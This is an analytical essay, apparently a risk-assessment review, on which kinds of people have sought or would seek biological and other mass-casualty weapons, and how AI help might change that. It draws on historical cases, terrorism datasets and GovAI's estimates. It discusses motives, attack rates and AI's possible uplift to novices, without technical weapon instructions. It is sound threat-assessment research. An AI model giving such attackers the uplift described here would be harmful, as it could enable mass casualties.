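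Such persistence is rare. GovAI estimates that 32 per cent of lone actors who put in at least a month of effort would last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. These estimates draw on bomb plots, earlier biological cases and a survey of forecasters, and have wide margins of error. The forecasters expected that, for people with only a bachelor's degree, most of the chance of success would come after at least six months of work. AI would therefore matter most if it sped up the work of people who would otherwise quit.

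Al-Qaeda's programme made less progress than Aum's. By 1999 its leaders had decided to seek chemical and biological weapons, partly because, as one of them wrote, their enemies kept saying how easy these were to make. They sought help from a Pakistani microbiologist and later put Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian recruit with a science degree, in charge of a small laboratory near Kandahar in Afghanistan. In 2001 Osama bin Laden also met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sympathised with him. The American invasion that autumn ended the work before it had produced a usable weapon. American forces found papers and equipment from the programme. Bin Laden told a journalist in November 2001 that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons, which was almost certainly untrue.

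This case is good evidence that the leaders of a large organisation wanted these weapons, but the war cut the programme short, so we can infer little about what such an organisation could achieve. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, proposes that a group needs three things before it uses a CBRN weapon: leaders who want it, material and technical ability. Al-Qaeda had such leaders. Harmouch (2026), writing in the *Washington Quarterly*, argues that the technical barriers have since weakened and that conditions are now far more permissive. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and its successor, Islamic State, did use chemical weapons, and they account for the peaks in START's data in 2007 and from 2014 to 2017. But those weapons were crude, and both groups were fighting a war in the places where they used them.

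In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Many people blamed al-Qaeda, because the letters contained Islamist slogans and arrived just after the September 11 attacks. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, and that he had acted alone. According to the FBI, he feared for the future of the vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on, and a national scare would revive support for it. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

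If the FBI was right, a man who worked in a government programme carried out the most skilled non-state biological attack on record, and his motive was not a terrorist ideology.

### The insider

An insider's job already provides the skill, materials or access that an attack requires. Ivins had decades of experience, lawful access to dangerous material and colleagues who expected to see him in the laboratory. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor and bacteriologist, had similar advantages. He was angry about his treatment as a trainee and infected at least 66 people, including patients and other medical staff, before his arrest in 1966. Suzuki and the Oregon commune together account for 93 per cent of the victims Carus could confirm.

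In 23 of Carus's 180 cases, the perpetrators had scientific or medical training, and 16 of those 23 involved a doctor or someone with the equivalent of a PhD in microbiology. In another 36 cases, the perpetrators had no such training, and there is evidence that they acquired an agent in only six of them. Carus found just one case in which someone without training used an agent. Binder reaches a similar conclusion from later data, finding that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and that when it occurs, it is criminal and involves insiders.

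Insiders such as Ivins and Suzuki belong to the small group of people who have both the skill and the intent to use these weapons, and they have carried out some of the worst biological attacks on record. An insider needs little help from an AI system in his own field, although he might want it for other tasks, such as planning. Better safeguards on chatbots would have done little to stop either man. Their cases are also evidence against the idea that a career and watchful colleagues reliably keep trained people from carrying out attacks.

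Scientists would be over-represented among known attackers even if they were no more willing to attack than anyone else, because skilled people are more likely to succeed and successes are more likely to be recorded. The known cases therefore don't show that training makes people dangerous. START's data on education have the same weakness. Of the 541 offenders in the data, 54 had at least some postgraduate education, but the education level of 393 is unknown, and a journalist is more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

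Chemical and other poisons may demand less skill. START's offender database includes 12 individuals who each carried out a plot that killed five or more people, and together they killed 203. All 12 had a criminal motive, and Binder thinks only one had an advanced education. Of the 184 people in the database who acted alone, 136 were criminals rather than committed ideologues, and 23 were Islamists or right-wing extremists.

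### What separates groups that tried from groups that didn't

Case histories can't show what is distinctive about attackers, because they leave out everyone with the same characteristics who never sought a CBRN weapon. Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh commune were religious cults, but thousands of other cults have been peaceful. Several statistical studies therefore compare violent groups that pursued these weapons with violent groups that did not.

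Many experts in the 1990s expected religious terrorists to be the most likely users of these weapons. In *Connections Can Be Toxic*, Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012) found no significant relationship between a terrorist organisation having a religious ideology and pursuing a CBRN weapon. In *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, McCann (2021) applied logistic regression to a newer dataset and found that, with other characteristics held fixed, an Islamic ideology was among the strongest predictors of pursuit.

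The two results can be reconciled. "Religious" covers many movements besides Islamist ones, so a link with one ideology could disappear in the broader category. McCann also included individuals, while Asal and colleagues studied only organisations. And a real relationship can fail to reach statistical significance, particularly when the outcome is this rare. Together the studies give some support to the belief that Islamist actors have pursued these weapons more often than other terrorists, but little to the belief that religion as such is what matters. Carus had reached much the same view without statistics. He thought the essential factors were an interest in mass casualties and an ideology that justified them, and that secular groups could have both.

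Islamists account for 199 of the 593 events in START's data and ethnic nationalists for 126. These raw totals don't show whether Islamist groups are more drawn to CBRN weapons than others are, because Islamist groups also carried out a great deal of ordinary terrorism in those years and would have a large total either way.

The same distinction resolves an apparent contradiction about size. Formal groups account for 64 per cent of START's events and individuals for only 14 per cent, yet McCann found that being an individual was another of the strongest predictors of pursuit. If 60 of 1,000 terrorist groups and 10 of 50 lone terrorists sought a CBRN weapon, groups would make up 86 per cent of the seekers, but a lone terrorist would be more than three times as likely as a group to be one. In real data, the comparison of likelihoods depends heavily on which lone terrorists the researchers found,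 because newspapers are more likely to report an attempted biological attack than a clumsy plan to stab somebody.

Neither finding implies that many lone actors try. To explain why nobody has yet carried out an epidemic attack, GovAI says that attempts are rare, in part because the work is so hard. It cites *An Army of One* (2014), Ackerman and Pinson's study of lone actors and small cells.

The best-supported belief is that well-connected groups are more likely to seek these weapons. Asal and colleagues found that organisations with allies were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons, as were those based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong links to the global economy and wider world. A later START brief on insurgent organisations also linked pursuit to having many allies, killing many people and being based in a wealthy country. Allies could plausibly pass on knowledge, contacts and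 recruits. But intelligence agencies watch deadly and well-connected groups more closely, so part of the pattern may arise because those groups' plots are more likely to be discovered.

A group's past actions may also be informative. *Breaking taboos*, which followed 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012, found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. Perhaps a group that has broken one widely shared rule of war finds it easier to break another. Outsiders can observe attacks on cultural sites more easily than a group's private discussions, but that doesn't show whether any of these patterns would identify the next group in advance.

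In START's study of insurgents, the factors associated with pursuing a weapon were not necessarily associated with obtaining one.

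## Motives for killing on a mass scale

Carus counts both the Rajneesh commune and Aum Shinrikyo as terrorists who used a biological agent. The commune wanted to make people too ill to vote, while the cult wanted to kill on an enormous scale. Anyone estimating how many people would use AI to help with a mass-casualty weapon has to tell such attackers apart, and can't do so by their skills and budgets.

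Knowing the name of an attacker's ideology is less useful than knowing whether they want many people to die, whether they would accept deaths among the people they claim to act for or care about, and whether they want to survive.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2023), lists four goals that a person willing to destroy the world might have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres thinks these goals are largely independent of motives, so two people with the same motive may want very different amounts of killing.

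The motives analysts discuss most are apocalyptic belief, the wish to end all human life, radical environmentalism, accelerationism, hatred of society, revenge, bargaining and a desire for status. Almost nobody who holds such beliefs is violent.

### Apocalyptic belief

Apocalyptic believers expect the present world to end soon, usually in a catastrophe followed by a better world. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. That is more than 90 million adults, so such a belief does not by itself lead people to commit mass murder.

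In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) define "cathartic utopianism" as the view that a corrupt world must perish so that a new one can begin. They regard only its activist strain as a threat, because its followers think they must destroy the world themselves, while other believers are content to prepare and wait.

A group's belief that the world is about to end does not by itself show whether it will attack strangers. Heaven's Gate, an American group, believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft would collect those who left their bodies behind. In March 1997, 39 members killed themselves, but they harmed nobody else. Aum Shinrikyo, which did attack strangers, expected a third world war that its own members would survive, and its leader came to believe that the cult had to start it. A group may also kill its own followers. The Movement for the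 Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan sect, killed 778 people in 2000 after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless.

An activist apocalyptic group wants mass deaths, but it usually expects a chosen few, including its own members, to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some believers accept the end of all physical life because they expect to continue in another form.

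### Ending human life

An omnicidal motive is the wish to kill all or nearly all people. Some people could reach it through pity and others through hatred.

The argument from pity starts with negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In its strongest form, only suffering counts. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this form would require a ruler who had a weapon that could kill everybody instantly and painlessly to use it, because this would prevent all future human suffering. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder".

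Kallenborn and Ackerman include strong negative utilitarianism among the ideologies that could motivate an attempt to cause human extinction, but they know of no violent group or individual that has explicitly adopted it. One reason may be that the argument depends on a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause appalling suffering and leave the rest alive to suffer more, so a consistent negative utilitarian has strong reasons to oppose it.

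Related views, such as antinatalism, don't call for killing. Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children, which implies nothing about people who already exist. But the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 held related views.

Some people may want to kill on a mass scale out of hatred alone, without a philosophy behind it. Torres's 2018 paper *Who Would Destroy the World?*, from which GovAI takes several of its examples, quotes a misanthrope who called humans the only evil animal and claimed to email the president every week, begging him to "push the button". The writer seems to have taken no action beyond sending these emails.

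### Radical environmentalism

Deep ecologists believe that nature has value beyond its usefulness to people. Some value other living things as highly as human life, and a few conclude that everything else needs to be rescued from humans.

The aims of these few vary widely. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola wanted far fewer people, and said he would give his own life to press a button that killed millions. RISE, a small American group of the early 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own enlightened members. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front calls humankind a "virus" that the planet must be rid of. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society and leave people to live without it.

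People who share an ideology can answer the three questions differently. Linkola was prepared to die, while RISE's members needed to survive and have somewhere to live. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that making the Earth uninhabitable would have defeated RISE's purpose.

Some environmentalist writing is as bloodthirsty as anything by a doomsday cult. A 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would wipe out humans and spare every other species. Environmentalists' actions have been much milder. Torres notes that the vast majority of their movements have been peaceful, and that even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without us, rejects violence and coercion. Linkola never attacked anyone before his death in 2020, aged 87.

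James Lee was an exception. In September 2010 he took hostages with a gun and explosives at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington, and a police sniper killed him after several hours. He regarded children as "catastrophic pollution" and wanted people to stop having them. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth. That may be right, but Lee's demands included better television programmes about nature, so he still hoped to persuade an audience.

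### Accelerationism and "nihilistic" violence

Accelerationists think society is beyond repair and want to hasten its collapse through violence. Many of those who turn violent belong to the far right and hope for a race war that their side will win. The gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 picked his victims by religion and wrote that he wanted to provoke conflict and destabilise society.

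An accelerationist wants deaths mainly for the reaction they will cause, and would not need a massacre if he could bring about collapse without one. He may accept heavy losses among his own people in the war he expects to follow, but he wants some of them to survive and win it.

American officials now put some of these people in a newer category, "nihilistic violent extremist", a term that federal court documents began to use in March 2025. NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, reproduces the FBI's definition, which covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious aims that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make society collapse by spreading indiscriminate disorder and destruction.

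The FBI's definition of nihilistic violent extremism requires a goal, the collapse of society, which accelerationists also want. Many people instead understand the term to mean violence with no political aim. Zacharias Pieri of the University of South Florida told PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, that violent extremists often want to change a particular policy, while nihilistic ones need not have a clear objective and are "gamifying violence in real life".

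Nikita Casap was one of the first people to receive the label. He killed his parents and, according to Ware, intended to assassinate President Trump next, which would have been a highly political crime. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports evidence of his ties to the Order of Nine Angles, which mixes occultism and accelerationism with Nazi ideas.

An article in Lawfare argues that the concept is unhelpful to counterterrorism analysts, and writers in Just Security argue that the definition is too broad yet still misses much nihilistic violence. A US Army report, quoted in Ken Klippenstein's *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, shortens the definition to "hatred of humanity or society", which combines two different motives. Someone who hates his society may be satisfied when it collapses, but someone who hates humanity would want to go on killing.

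It is also hard to tell from the label how many people someone wants to kill. In September 2025 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them concerned nihilistic violent extremism. NCITE's main example is 764, an online network whose members coerce individual children into hurting themselves. That is vile, but it is not mass killing, so Patel's figure is not a count of people who want mass death. Those who do attack crowds may not identify with any group whose losses would trouble them, and many expect to die.

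### Revenge, bargaining and status

People who want revenge usually blame specific people. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, had fought his town for years over zoning and fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another for more than two hours and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents thought he had deliberately avoided hurting anyone. Someone with a grudge like his is likely to target only a few particular victims, though others can be harmed too. Mitsuru Suzuki, the Japanese doctor who infected patients, was angry at his superiors. Torres worries about somebody who blames civilisation as a whole, as Heemeyer blamed his town.

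Someone who wants to bargain needs others to believe in the weapon but would rather not use it. GovAI takes an example from Carus, in which a Chechen separatist leader threatened to get biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners. Such a person wants to survive, along with his own people, and gains nothing from killing if the other side gives in. Most of the threats in Carus's survey involved no actual weapon. The danger comes from a bargainer who gets a real weapon to make the threat credible and then finds that nobody will negotiate.

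Other attackers want fame. The two students who killed 13 people and then themselves at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Their largest bombs failed. According to Torres, those bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Fame is an unusual motive because the number of people an attacker aims to kill depends on how many earlier attackers killed, so each new atrocity raises the target for the next attacker.

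People can be fascinated by a weapon without wanting to hurt anyone. In the 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, tried to build a nuclear reactor in a garden shed. He put his neighbours at risk, but his motive was scientific glory. If he had asked a chatbot for help, a company that saw only his questions might have taken him for a terrorist.

### How the answers differ

The table gives the usual answers for people who hold each motive and are willing to act on it violently.

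| Motive | Wants many deaths? | Accepts deaths on own side? | Wants to survive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic belief | Yes, to bring in a new world | Often, if a chosen few remain | Usually | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Ending all human life | Yes, everyone | Yes | No | No clear case |
| Radical environmentalism | Varies, from a few to everyone | Often | Varies | RISE |
| Accelerationism | Yes, as a means to collapse | Some | Often | Christchurch gunman |
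| Hatred of society | Sometimes | May have no side | Often not | Casap, on the FBI's label |
| Revenge | Usually only those blamed | Rarely | Often not | Heemeyer |
| Bargaining | No | No | Yes | Chechen leader |
| Status | Enough to be remembered | Often indifferent | Often not | Columbine gunmen |
| Fascination | No | No | Yes | Hahn |

There is no clear historical case of the one motive that sets no limit on killing. Apocalyptic and environmental extremists have the next fewest limits, and each type has produced at least one group that wanted death on a vast scale. People motivated by revenge or bargaining are much more common, but they usually have reasons to stop.

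The second question matters especially for an epidemic, which would spread among the attacker's own people. GovAI reports an argument that this may trouble lone actors less, since they have fewer allies and fewer people they consider their own.

### Who would press the button?

In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres criticizes the study of human extinction for dwelling on weapons and neglecting the people who might use them. Torres compares a world where virtually everyone can get many kinds of world-ending weapon with a world where only one such weapon exists and a quarter of the population can get it. Although fewer people can get a weapon in the second world, it may not be safer if its people are warlike and those in the first are gentle.

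In *Agential Risks*, Torres sorts people by whether they would press a button that ends the world. Most political terrorists would not, because they want to change the world and need it to exist. Governments would not press it either. Torres argues that anyone who deliberately caused extinction would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, and that no notable group has been both. But the ideas such a group would need already circulate, and Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more apocalyptic and environmental extremists. Individuals may be the larger worry, and Torres thinks the Columbine gunmen would have pressed the button.

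The 2018 paper adds 15 case studies and evidence of online communities whose members discuss using pathogens and accept that innocent people would die. It is good evidence that some people would like humanity gone.

GovAI distinguishes between people who would tell a pollster that a pandemic was a good thing, people who would press a button to start one, which takes no work, and people who would take real steps to make a pathogen. It counts intent as meaningful only if someone would put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort.

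GovAI tried to estimate how many people in the American audience for misanthropic, deep-ecological and apocalyptic ideas support violence, and how many commit it. It gauged that audience largely from the size of online forums and the volume of internet searches, then applied rates of support and violence from better-studied movements.

| Group in the United States | GovAI's median estimate |
|---|---|
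| People with a belief whose extreme form could justify an epidemic | 330,000 |
| People who support the extreme form | 27,000 |
| Attempts to cause an epidemic in a year | 0.1 |

That is about one attempt a year for every three million believers. GovAI admits that its method is rough, and its 90 per cent range for yearly attempts is 0.006 to 1.7. Forum members may be joking. GovAI also assumes that between 10 and 50 per cent of violent acts by these extremists would be attempts to start an epidemic, which seems high, since the violent ones have so far preferred guns and bombs.

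For comparison, GovAI estimates that about 450,000 Americans on the right think political murder can be justified. There are about 20 far-right attacks and plots a year, or one for every 22,000 of those people.

GovAI was also unpersuaded by most of Torres's case studies, and treated only about three of the 15 as close parallels to someone who would deliberately start an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, a researcher whose work GovAI draws on, reviewed organisations that had sought CBRN weapons since 1970 and judged which would have pursued a pandemic agent if that had been feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including RISE, al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

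With eight billion people alive, Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity. But they argue that one person would find this much harder than a group would, and that a group needs members who share the aim. They concluded in 2023 that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause such harm, at least in the near to medium term. That conclusion depends partly on attackers needing accomplices. If an AI system can do the work of several specialists, a lone attacker no longer has to recruit specialists who also want to exterminate humanity.

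These low rates all come from a world where killing on such a scale is very hard, and nobody knows how much they would change if it became easy. Airline pilots offer a rough test, because they could kill a planeload of people within minutes on any flight. GovAI counts six attempts at murder-suicide by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, and calculates a rate of one a year for every three million pilots. If all eight billion people had a button that would end the world, more than 2,500 a year would press it at that rate. Ending the world is a much stranger wish than crashing an aircraft, and GovAI assumes that epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer. But even at a hundredth of the pilots' rate, somebody would probably press the button within a month or two.

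Torres is therefore right if mass murder takes only the press of a button, but GovAI's figures are a better guide if it takes months of difficult and frightening work. The historical rates become less reassuring as AI removes more of that work.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski, who had taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, is the hardest person to classify. Between 1978 and 1995, his 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. If past weapon choices reveal what a person wants, he wanted to kill a few people. He aimed most of the bombs at people or offices he associated with modern technology, and as far as anyone knows he never tried to get a biological weapon.

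Some of the experts and writers GovAI consulted reject that inference. They name Kaczynski, alongside Aum Shinrikyo, as someone who might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible in his day. They are right that a person's choice of weapon shows only what he preferred among the weapons he could get. Kaczynski could not have made a virus alone in a cabin without electricity in 1978, so his not making one is weak evidence about what he would do now. His patience is also worrying, because he kept going in secret for 17 years and GovAI expects few lone actors to keep going for even one year.

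Ted Kaczynski would not have refused an AI system's help on principle. In the manifesto the *Washington Post* published in September 1995, he advised revolutionaries to use modern technology only to attack the technological system.

Kaczynski's aims are better evidence than his weapons of whether he would have wanted to cause an epidemic, and they suggest that it would have suited him badly. He wanted to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society. He accepted that many people would die if industry broke down suddenly, but their deaths were not his goal. Torres, who classes him as neither suicidal nor omnicidal, thinks he would probably have pressed a button that ended civilisation. But an epidemic kills people and leaves the factories standing, and the survivors might well demand more biotechnology. It would have served his purpose only if it killed so many people that industry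 could no longer run.

His attitude to killing strangers may also have changed. In 1979 one of his bombs caught fire aboard an airliner, which landed safely. In a 1995 letter to the *New York Times*, he claimed to be glad the attempt had failed, because some of the passengers would have been innocent. He was trying to get his manifesto published at the time, so he had good reason to sound restrained.

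It is unclear whether Kaczynski believed his own theory. In a private journal in 1971, he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". If that was still his motive later, killing millions of strangers with a disease would have done little to satisfy him. The experts who think he might have turned to biology have a better case if the manifesto was sincere.

On this evidence, it is possible but unlikely that Kaczynski would have tried to cause an epidemic. GovAI counts him among about three close parallels, so leaving him out would shorten the list by about a third. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in GovAI's estimate of how often anyone would try, which has an upper bound a hundred times its lower bound.

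### Mixed and changing motives

Most attackers are hard to classify by a single motive. Kaczynski wrote as an enemy of industrial society, admitted to wanting revenge, and later tried to bargain by offering to stop killing if his manifesto was published. One of the Columbine gunmen wrote of his hatred of human beings, which would make him a misanthrope. Torres thinks both gunmen wanted revenge on bullies, though other writers dispute this, and their wish to match the Oklahoma City bombing suggests they wanted status.

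The internet may make such mixtures more common. A teenager who opened fire at a Colorado high school in September 2025 had praised far-right mass murderers online. He had also replied to a comment that used the slang of incels, an online subculture of men who resent their lack of sexual partners. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that neither influence appears to have been his main motive, and that the FBI would probably have investigated him as a nihilistic violent extremist if he had lived.

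Attackers also sometimes give false reasons. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he put Islamist slogans in his anthrax letters but sent them because he was worried about a vaccine programme. GovAI suggests that many lone attackers might decide to cause an epidemic first and work out an ideology afterwards. It compares them with the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, who had no clear political motive and whom the *New York Times* described as "intent on perpetrating mass violence".

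Sincere beliefs can change too. Forensic psychiatrists use the term "extreme overvalued belief" for a conviction that a person shares with others in a group, takes pleasure in and defends. It is not a medical condition. Over time the belief can grow more dominant and harder to challenge, and the person may become willing to use violence for it. Somebody who joins a forum to complain about humanity, with no wish to hurt anyone, might have a settled wish to do so three years later.

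An analyst can deal with some of this by recording several motives for one person and answering the three questions from what that person has written and done, regardless of the label. Estimates that start from the number of believers are harder to fix, because they leave out anyone who first wants to kill and only later looks for a belief. GovAI considers its own belief-based estimate more likely to be too low than too high, partly for this reason.

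## Why an attacker would choose or reject these weapons

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, wanted to know whether terrorists would ever use a nuclear weapon. In 1975 he told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", and many people came to accept this as a reason to think they wouldn't. Most attacks of that decade now seem relatively tame, and some bombers telephoned a warning first (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

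Jenkins (1977), in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, set out the argument more fully. Some groups had or could get the resources to build a crude nuclear device, yet he knew of none that had even tried to obtain the material. His strongest evidence was that terrorists already had dynamite and submachine guns and could have killed many more people with them than they did. Difficulty doesn't explain this restraint, so Jenkins looked to their aims. He didn't treat aims as the only explanation, writing that terrorists' preference for an audience "may explain" why they had not used chemical or biological weapons, "apart from the technical difficulties involved".

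Later attacks undermined the maxim. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), Jenkins estimated that the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. He now thought many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He argued that long, brutal conflicts had worn away their scruples and that more squeamish members had dropped out. As terrorism became commonplace, attacks had to kill more people to make the news. He also argued that ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political programmes. According to *Catastrophe Update*, his former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman had challenged the maxim years earlier. In *How New Is the New Terrorism?* (2004), Duyvesteyn doubted that terrorism had changed so much, and questioned whether indiscriminate attacks and the use of weapons of mass destruction were new.

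The rising death tolls come from the worst attacks of each decade, which reveal little about the typical attacker. GovAI reports that only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and about a tenth of those in the United States kill anyone. It takes this as a sign of poor planning because it assumes that most attackers are trying to kill. If many aren't, the same figures are evidence of restraint. Jenkins himself thought in 2006 that some terrorists still did less than they could. In a 2016 working paper in which he and Lauder took opposite sides, he called the threat of nuclear terrorism overblown.

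### Attention and concessions

An attacker who wants publicity can get it without killing thousands of people. Jenkins pointed out that the word "nuclear" is frightening in itself, so a well-publicised hoax, or even a failed attack on a power station, might cause almost as much alarm as a real weapon.

Concessions are harder to get. Jenkins couldn't see how anyone would turn the destructive power of a nuclear weapon into equally large political gains. To change a government's policy permanently, the blackmailers would have to keep up the threat without anyone finding or betraying them. If they demanded a homeland and got one, its inhabitants would become hostages, because the country they had blackmailed could retaliate against them.

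All this assumes that the attacker wants something an audience or a government can give, but many apocalyptic and misanthropic extremists don't. Even someone who wants publicity might be drawn to a pathogen, because a novel weapon would be especially shocking, as GovAI notes.

A more basic objection is that terrorists don't choose their methods to achieve their goals. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay that GovAI cites, describes terrorist groups as self-sabotaging and generally ineffective, and concludes that people engage in terrorism to socialise or seek status. If so, a group's political goals are a poor guide to the weapons it will use. But that doesn't make a CBRN weapon more likely. People who want status among their friends will probably use the same methods as their friends, and GovAI lists terrorists' lack of strategy as one reason to expect few attempts.

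### Supporters and the attacker's own side

Mass killing could also alienate the people a group depends on for support. According to Jenkins's later account, the terrorists of the 1970s wanted to hold their groups together and avoid the kind of outrage that leads to a crackdown. Even jihadists who believed God required the slaughter of infidels argued among themselves about how many Muslim deaths were acceptable.

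A contagious disease makes this problem much worse, because the attacker can't control who catches it or stop it once he has what he wants. GovAI notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. The groups may have wanted to spare their own side, or they may have thought these weapons were easier to develop.

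A lone actor has no supporters to lose, and some ideologies accept any number of deaths, including the believer's own. Technology might weaken restraint further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that advances in biology may eventually allow attacks on people of particular ancestry. An attacker motivated by racial hatred would then have less reason to fear harming his own side.

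These replies are sound, but the people they describe are badly placed to act. A group's supporters restrain it, but they also supply money and recruits, which a loner lacks. In 1977, Jenkins thought a few mentally disturbed individuals might use a nuclear weapon if they got one, but that they were further from getting one than anybody else. They would need either an enormous jump in ability or some change that made the task much easier.

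Amodei thinks AI could be that change. In the same essay, he argues that AI will raise a "disturbed loner" who lacks the discipline or skill to kill many people to the level of a virologist with a PhD. He thinks attacks are unlikely as soon as this becomes possible, but he worries about the risk added up over millions of people and a few years. His argument is more convincing about skill than about discipline, because a chatbot can explain why an experiment failed, but the loner still needs the discipline to repeat it.

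### Weapons that are easier and more certain

Guns, vehicles and bombs are easier to obtain than CBRN weapons and more likely to work. Jenkins observed that when analysts plan an attack from the terrorists' point of view, some of the operations that worry governments look less attractive. Real terrorists may consider many methods but keep returning to familiar ones. GovAI notes that even al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of using several aircraft on September 11 because of the plan's scale and complexity. They went ahead anyway, so such caution doesn't rule out an unprecedented attack.

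A failed attempt also wastes time and may attract the police. GovAI compares a person who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a person who expects it to take three months, with a 20 per cent chance. The second project offers 80 times the chance of success per month of work, so more people would presumably think it worth trying. GovAI assumes that capable biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as capable bachelor's graduates, partly for this reason and partly because the PhDs are more aware that the option exists.

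This restraint, unlike a fear of losing supporters, has little to do with how many deaths the attacker wants, and it could disappear if the work became easier.

### Difficulty or unwillingness

The lack of epidemic attacks so far could mean that terrorists have found them too difficult or that they haven't wanted to carry them out.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, emphasise that biological weapons are difficult to develop, reasoning that more states and terrorist groups would otherwise have succeeded. Living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage, so working with them involves long trial and error. The shortage of successes is stronger evidence of difficulty for states, several of which tried hard and still struggled, than for terrorists, because it could also mean that few terrorists wanted the weapon. Lentzos and colleagues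 also acknowledge that social and organisational circumstances shape the choice of weapon.

The explanation matters a great deal for AI. Suppose an attacker compares weapons roughly like this:

appeal = chance of success × value he places on the result − cost of trying

In an invented example, a bomb has a 50 per cent chance of success, a value of 10 to the attacker and a cost of 1, so its appeal is 4 (50 per cent of 10, minus 1). A pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of success and a cost of 5, but help from AI raises the chance to 10 per cent and lowers the cost to 3. An attacker who wants mass death values an epidemic at 100, while one who needs public support values it at −100.

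| Attacker | Bomb | Pathogen without AI | Pathogen with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longs for mass death | 4 | −4 | 7 |
| Needs public support | 4 | −6 | −13 |

An attacker who wants mass death and one who needs public support both use bombs today, so an analyst who looked only at their choice of weapon couldn't tell them apart. With AI, the first would switch to a pathogen, while the second would find a pathogen even less appealing because it would be more likely to work.

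Few people do sums like these, but the same reasoning applies to rougher judgments. If difficulty is the main reason more people haven't tried, easier access will lead more to try, and estimates based on past attempts will be too low. If the main reason is that these weapons don't suit attackers' aims, those estimates should hold up even as AI improves. GovAI takes a middle position, assuming that AI coaching would double the share of capable novices who try, but not the share of PhDs.

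One way to help separate the explanations is to compare, as Jenkins does, how much harm attackers do with ordinary weapons and how much they could do. An attacker who warns the police before his bomb explodes is unlikely to want an epidemic, but one who kills as many strangers as his weapons allow might want one, and difficulty may be all that stops him. Researchers could study how many past attackers of this second kind had considered deadlier weapons.

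Records of abandoned plans would be even more useful. Some plotters in START's data dropped a CBRN weapon and went on to plan a conventional attack. They were clearly still willing to use violence, which suggests that the weapon was the obstacle. But a plotter might also switch because he decided that a CBRN weapon would kill the wrong people. Diaries, letters and court testimony could show which reason he gave at the time, before legal advice could influence his account.

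Researchers can also look for cases where a group's aims stayed the same but a weapon became easier to get. Islamic State's use of chemical weapons suggests that access mattered, but the war it was fighting may also have changed what its leaders were willing to do.

People who already have the skills provide a further check. GovAI's figures imply that about 30,000 biology PhDs could make a virus in a laboratory. If that number had been constant for 30 years and none of them had tried to start an epidemic, there would have been 900,000 person-years without an attempt. Under a standard statistical rule, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit here is therefore about 3.3 attempts per million people a year, close to the top of GovAI's range for PhDs.

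Such a rate would be too low to notice among 30,000 people. But by GovAI's figures, 2.2 million bachelor's graduates could make a virus with AI coaching, and the same rate among them would produce about seven attempts a year. The true rate could just as well be a thousand times lower. Experts' good behaviour so far is therefore only mildly reassuring.

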